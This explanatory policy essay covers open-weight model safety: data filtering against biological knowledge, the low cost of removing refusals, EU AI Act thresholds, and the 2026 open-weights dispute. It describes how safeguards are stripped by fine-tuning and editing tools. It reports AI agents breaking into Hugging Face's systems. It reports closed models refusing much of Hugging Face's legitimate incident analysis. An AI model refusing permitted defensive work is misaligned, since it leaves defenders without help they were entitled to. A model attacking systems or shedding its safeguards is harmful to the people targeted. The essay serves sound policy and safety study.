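The defences described so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In 2023, Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, described fine-tuning as usually adding a minimal "wrapper" to a model's abilities. The abilities remain, and a little further training can bring them back.

Restoring missing knowledge requires finding material that covers the subject and training the model on enough of it, because a model can seldom infer one fact from another. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 150 times the 2 million assumed in the earlier estimate for removing refusals.

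To create this kind of gap, O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology related to biological weapons out of their training data. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers, then searched every document in the pretraining data for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training set without further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest, while the milder version used a small classifier to review some of the rest and kept those it classified as harmless.

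The team then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. On multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models 34 to 35 per cent, while guessing at random would score 25. Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. On a harder version of the test, which doesn't show the model the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance.

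Filtering added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training, and the filtered model's general knowledge stayed within about a point of the unfiltered model's. Filtering may have taken a larger share of machine time. It occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. The GPUs may have been idle for part of that time, though, because keyword matching runs on ordinary processors. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

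The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on scientific papers about them. The post-training defences used for comparison, including circuit breaking, lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They argue that good training data could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The project that created their biology papers and test questions, along with similar material for other subjects, cost more than $200,000. They estimate that collecting suitable data could cost someone removing the safeguard tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts. If so, the data would cost at least a hundred times as much as the GPU time.

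That estimate could be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which someone removing the safeguards wouldn't need. It could also be too low, because the material was a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and dangerous information would probably be harder to obtain. The researchers say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the result of training on it.

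### Where filtering stops working

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages.

This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model. But the model may still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining information from several, and filtering wouldn't prevent that.

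Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using dangerous information in a prompt, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt. Adding false biology to the training data to strengthen the filtering didn't help. It raised the models' scores on several tests, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

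Filtering also protects much less against behavior that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other, and it was more vulnerable to some prompts. The researchers suspect that filtering works only for precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model can attempt to answer a harmful request even if it has never seen such an answer.

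All this evidence comes from small models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no chat training and were less capable than other open-weight models of similar size. The tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions. A better attack might have recovered more knowledge.

Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the documents on the target subjects, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. The stricter filter therefore discards a good deal of ordinary biology, which might matter to a hospital or a drug company even if general test scores hardly change. The classifier reduces this loss but lets more of the target material through.

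The problem is worse for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of software as programming does. Even after Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor at hacking. A developer that wants its model to find and fix security flaws has to teach it much of what an attacker would need to know.

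## What cheap removal means for release decisions and rules

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should judge the model by what it can do without its refusals. Removing refusals from a model that fits on one data-centre GPU costs a few dollars, and downloading a copy that someone else has altered is free. Anyone planning a serious crime would spend more than that on almost every other part of the plan, so a developer that counts refusals as protection against such a person will underestimate the danger of the release.

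A model that could do little harm without refusals passes the test, even if people can remove them easily, so this argument doesn't imply that open weights are too dangerous to publish. The test becomes hard to pass only as models become more capable.

Some developers already work roughly this way. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI removed its refusals and tried to make it more dangerous. According to The Irish Times, a person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. How well this policy works depends largely on what Meta accepts as a mitigation. Refusal training shouldn't count for an open-weight model, but filtering the training data can count for subjects where it works.

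### Casual misuse, effort and added risk

Refusals still do some good in an open-weight model because many people use it as released. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worries less about the information altered models give than about the encouragement they offer. WXXI News reports that some respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. An unaltered model would usually refuse that person, even on an unmonitored home computer.

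How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model and refusals put off 950 of them. If the harm is threatening messages, and everyone would send about the same number, refusals prevent 95 per cent of it. Now suppose the harm is a biological attack. Say each of the 950 who give up had one chance in a million of succeeding, and each of the 50 who persist has one in 1,000. Without refusals, the expected number of attacks is:

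950 × 0.000001 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.00095 + 0.05 ≈ 0.051

Refusals remove only the 0.00095, which is less than 2 per cent of the total. The numbers are invented, but persistent people probably are more skilled. Refusals are therefore worth training into a model that many people will use casually, but they matter very little when estimating the worst that someone could do with it.

Another reply is that even a small effort deters people. There is some evidence for this, since the number of altered models published each month nearly quadrupled after a new tool reduced direct editing to a single command. But that evidence is about people who make altered models, and a user only has to find one. WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another member recommended the tool. For the largest models, the main deterrent is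 the hardware needed to run them, rather than the effort of removing refusals.

The most serious objection is that a release adds little risk if people can already get an equally capable model without refusals. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it published gpt-oss. The argument is sound if it compares the new model, with its refusals removed, to the best altered model already available. That comparison supports releasing a mid-range model, but it gives much weaker support for releasing a model like Kimi K3, which was more capable than earlier open-weight models.

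Measuring only the risk that each release adds also lets the total risk build up over a series of releases, as OpenAI's team acknowledged. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date would reveal the increase, but it would also hold a developer responsible for risk that it could no longer prevent by keeping its own model private.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are ordinary files. A developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it can't delete or change the copies on other people's machines, which work without an internet connection. If the developer releases a corrected version, anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

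Software companies have a similar problem with programs people have already installed, but security patches often work because users install them to protect their own computers. A patch that restored a model's refusals would mostly protect other people, so someone who wants to misuse the model would have no reason to install it. The developer of a closed model can replace it without users' cooperation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

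A model can also become more dangerous after its release. With better training methods or software tools, the same weights may yield abilities that nobody found in the original tests. A developer can retest and restrict a closed model, but can only publish a warning about an open one.

People on both sides of the 2026 dispute over open weights accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models, concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

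### Controls that remain after release

Websites that host models can remove altered copies or restrict access to them. This makes the copies harder to find, which matters most for casual users. These measures could have a noticeable effect, since three accounts made more than half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face. But people can still use copies they have already downloaded, and other sites can host the same files.

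The software that removes refusals is harder to restrict. GitHub, which hosts the code of the automated editing tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security work. The tool's developer told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if hosting sites take down altered models.

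A site that banned every altered model would also affect legitimate users. Hunter said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, and the chief executive of the security company Alice mentioned cybersecurity research. WXXI News cites the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment commissioned by the British government, which warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public.

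Licences can deter companies that have something to lose in court. A developer can forbid certain uses and sue a business that ignores the terms, but it can't easily sue an anonymous person who runs the model at home, because it wouldn't know that the person had broken the terms.

European rules also limit what a licence can say if the developer wants the exemptions for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer may verify users' identities and add proportionate safety terms that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model for weapons would seem to be allowed, but a ban on removing refusals is more doubtful because it restricts modification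 rather than use. The most capable models don't qualify for these exemptions under any licence, so the question matters less for them.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers can add the same safeguards outside the model as the developer of a closed model. This matters most for models too large to run at home. But these companies don't have to add them, and the startup that sells an altered GLM-5.3 leaves moderation to its customers. A law could require such companies to use filters, but it would apply only to those under the government's jurisdiction.

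The remaining controls apply where the harm would happen and work regardless of which model someone used. A DNA synthesis company can screen its orders, a bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders that long to do this work.

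These controls don't cover every kind of misuse. The altered Gemma 3 model in the Financial Times' tests wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The text itself is the harm in such cases, so there is no later stage to block. Police can prosecute people who make or share it where that is illegal, but only after finding out about it.

### The one-third line

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops the model and first supplies it in the EU. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

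Removing refusals uses far less than that. The table compares the threshold with estimates for three kinds of training. The last row covers the attack in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore knowledge they had filtered out of a model's training data.

| Training after release | Share of the original training | Distance below the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised removal, Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 in 7.5 million | 2.5 million times |
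| Reinforcement learning on 64 requests, Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 in 700,000 | about 230,000 times |
| Restoring filtered knowledge, 6.9 billion | 1 in 1,800 | about 600 times |

To reach the line with the smaller Llama 3, someone would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

This would take about 560,000 GPU-hours on A100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, and would cost about $830,000 at $1.50 an hour. Volkov removed the model's refusals for less than 50 cents.

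Someone who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took can use a fixed figure. The figure is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Even the lower figure is about 330,000 times the estimated computation used in the supervised run for the smaller Llama 3.

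The Commission set the threshold high to avoid treating every company that adapts a model as the developer of a new one, and because it expected a modification of this size to use a lot of new data and change the model significantly. It tied the threshold to the original model's training so that people who modify small or large models would face the same test. It also acknowledged that few modifications might meet the criterion yet, and called it "primarily forward-looking".

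These are sensible reasons for sparing a company that fine-tunes a model on its own manuals, but computation still isn't a good measure of whether someone has removed a safeguard. The Commission couldn't fix this by lowering the threshold. A removal run on 2 million tokens is no larger than many ordinary fine-tuning jobs, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless adaptations.

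The guidelines can also be read another way. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion". Removing refusals leaves a model's generality and capabilities largely unchanged, but it could change the systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment.

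The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the one-third threshold more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with exceeding that threshold. Neither document binds the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, so it is uncertain whether a company selling an altered version of a very capable model in the EU would count as its provider. A hobbyist who shares one for free may have none of these duties, because they apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

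The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the version described here. The date may be a mistake, but if the Commission has revised the text, the line could have moved.

### What the EU asks of the original developer

The Commission makes anyone who heavily modifies a model responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. By the same logic, the original provider should be responsible for changes it can foresee. Refusal removal is foreseeable, since people have removed refusals from well-known open-weight models within days of release or sooner.

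The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce risks that arise from the models' use. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

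A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show compliance. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, and that developers should keep checking whether their mitigations work. For an open-weight model, a check that left out fine-tuning and direct editing would miss the cheapest ways to defeat the safeguards. A developer that relied on refusal training alone would have trouble showing that this safeguard was adequate.

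The code nevertheless lists refusal training among its examples of mitigations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Another example is to start with registered users, who use the model through the company's own service, and widen access after a period of successful monitoring. This gives the developer some evidence before it publishes the weights. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

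Developers must also protect models with systemic risk against theft. This duty is useful only until the developer releases the weights, because after that anyone can download them.

The Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover foreign developers who supply models in the EU, but a developer can explicitly exclude the EU from its distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider and takes on the legal duty. The exclusion doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

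### Attention in Washington

In late April 2026, Hunter's centre, which receives support from the Department of Homeland Security, organised a demonstration of models without refusals that members of the US House of Representatives attended. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he found it frightening how readily available the software was. He warned that people could use it to manipulate others and to build weapons of mass destruction. The demonstration showed how easily a model will agree to help, but it was weaker evidence of how useful that help would be to someone building such a weapon.

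By July, US policymakers had turned their attention to China. Congressional committees opened inquiries into American firms that used Chinese models, according to The State of AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing from American companies. Officials were also reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

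Such a ban would do little to stop refusal removal, because people also remove refusals from American models, including those of Meta, Google and OpenAI. Amodei also argued in his post that the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate US businesses, so a ban on business use would miss them.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The threat of restrictions prompted the open letter of 24 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the success of Kimi K3 was the immediate trigger. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that the letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. PPC Land counted 77 organisations by the time Anthropic replied on 27 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a week later. Google and OpenAI also signed,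 although both sell closed models.

Much of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices, and that they keep customers from depending on one supplier. These benefits are real and don't depend on whether refusals last. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers has no reason to remove the model's refusals.

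On safety, the letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. It adds that many researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Open weights have helped safety research, and most experiments on refusal removal would have been impossible without them. But finding a weakness in open-source software usually leads to a fix that users want to install. Researchers have repeatedly shown that refusals are easy to remove, and they still have no dependable fix.

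In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customers' control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute.

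Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. For the tests to work on open-weight models, testers would have to remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Otherwise a model could pass by declining to answer, and anyone could remove its refusals after release. Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too.

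Both positions oppose a ban and differ mainly over when to act. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. That approach works better for products that a company can withdraw. An open-weight model would already be on thousands of computers when it was first shown to cause serious harm, which is a strong argument for testing the most capable models before release. The letter's caution is more persuasive for smaller models, where tests would burden many developers and probably find little danger.

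Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business model can help predict its view. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and launched an alliance that calls such models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't explain every position, since OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour of their competitors.

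### When defenders needed an open model

Hugging Face had good evidence for the letter's claim about defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems, and its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

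The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026), and they refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, so it has an interest in the lesson. But its account is specific, and it shows that safeguards that stop criminals can also stop the people investigating their crimes. Attack success rates don't measure this drawback of refusals. The company recommends that defenders prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

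The case is better evidence for open weights than for removing refusals. Hugging Face names the ordinary GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention altering it. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

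The attack also shows the limits of keeping weights private. OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including one not yet released, had driven the attack. No outsider had downloaded those models or removed their refusals. But OpenAI could still stop them and change how it ran them, which Z.ai could not do with a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's machine.
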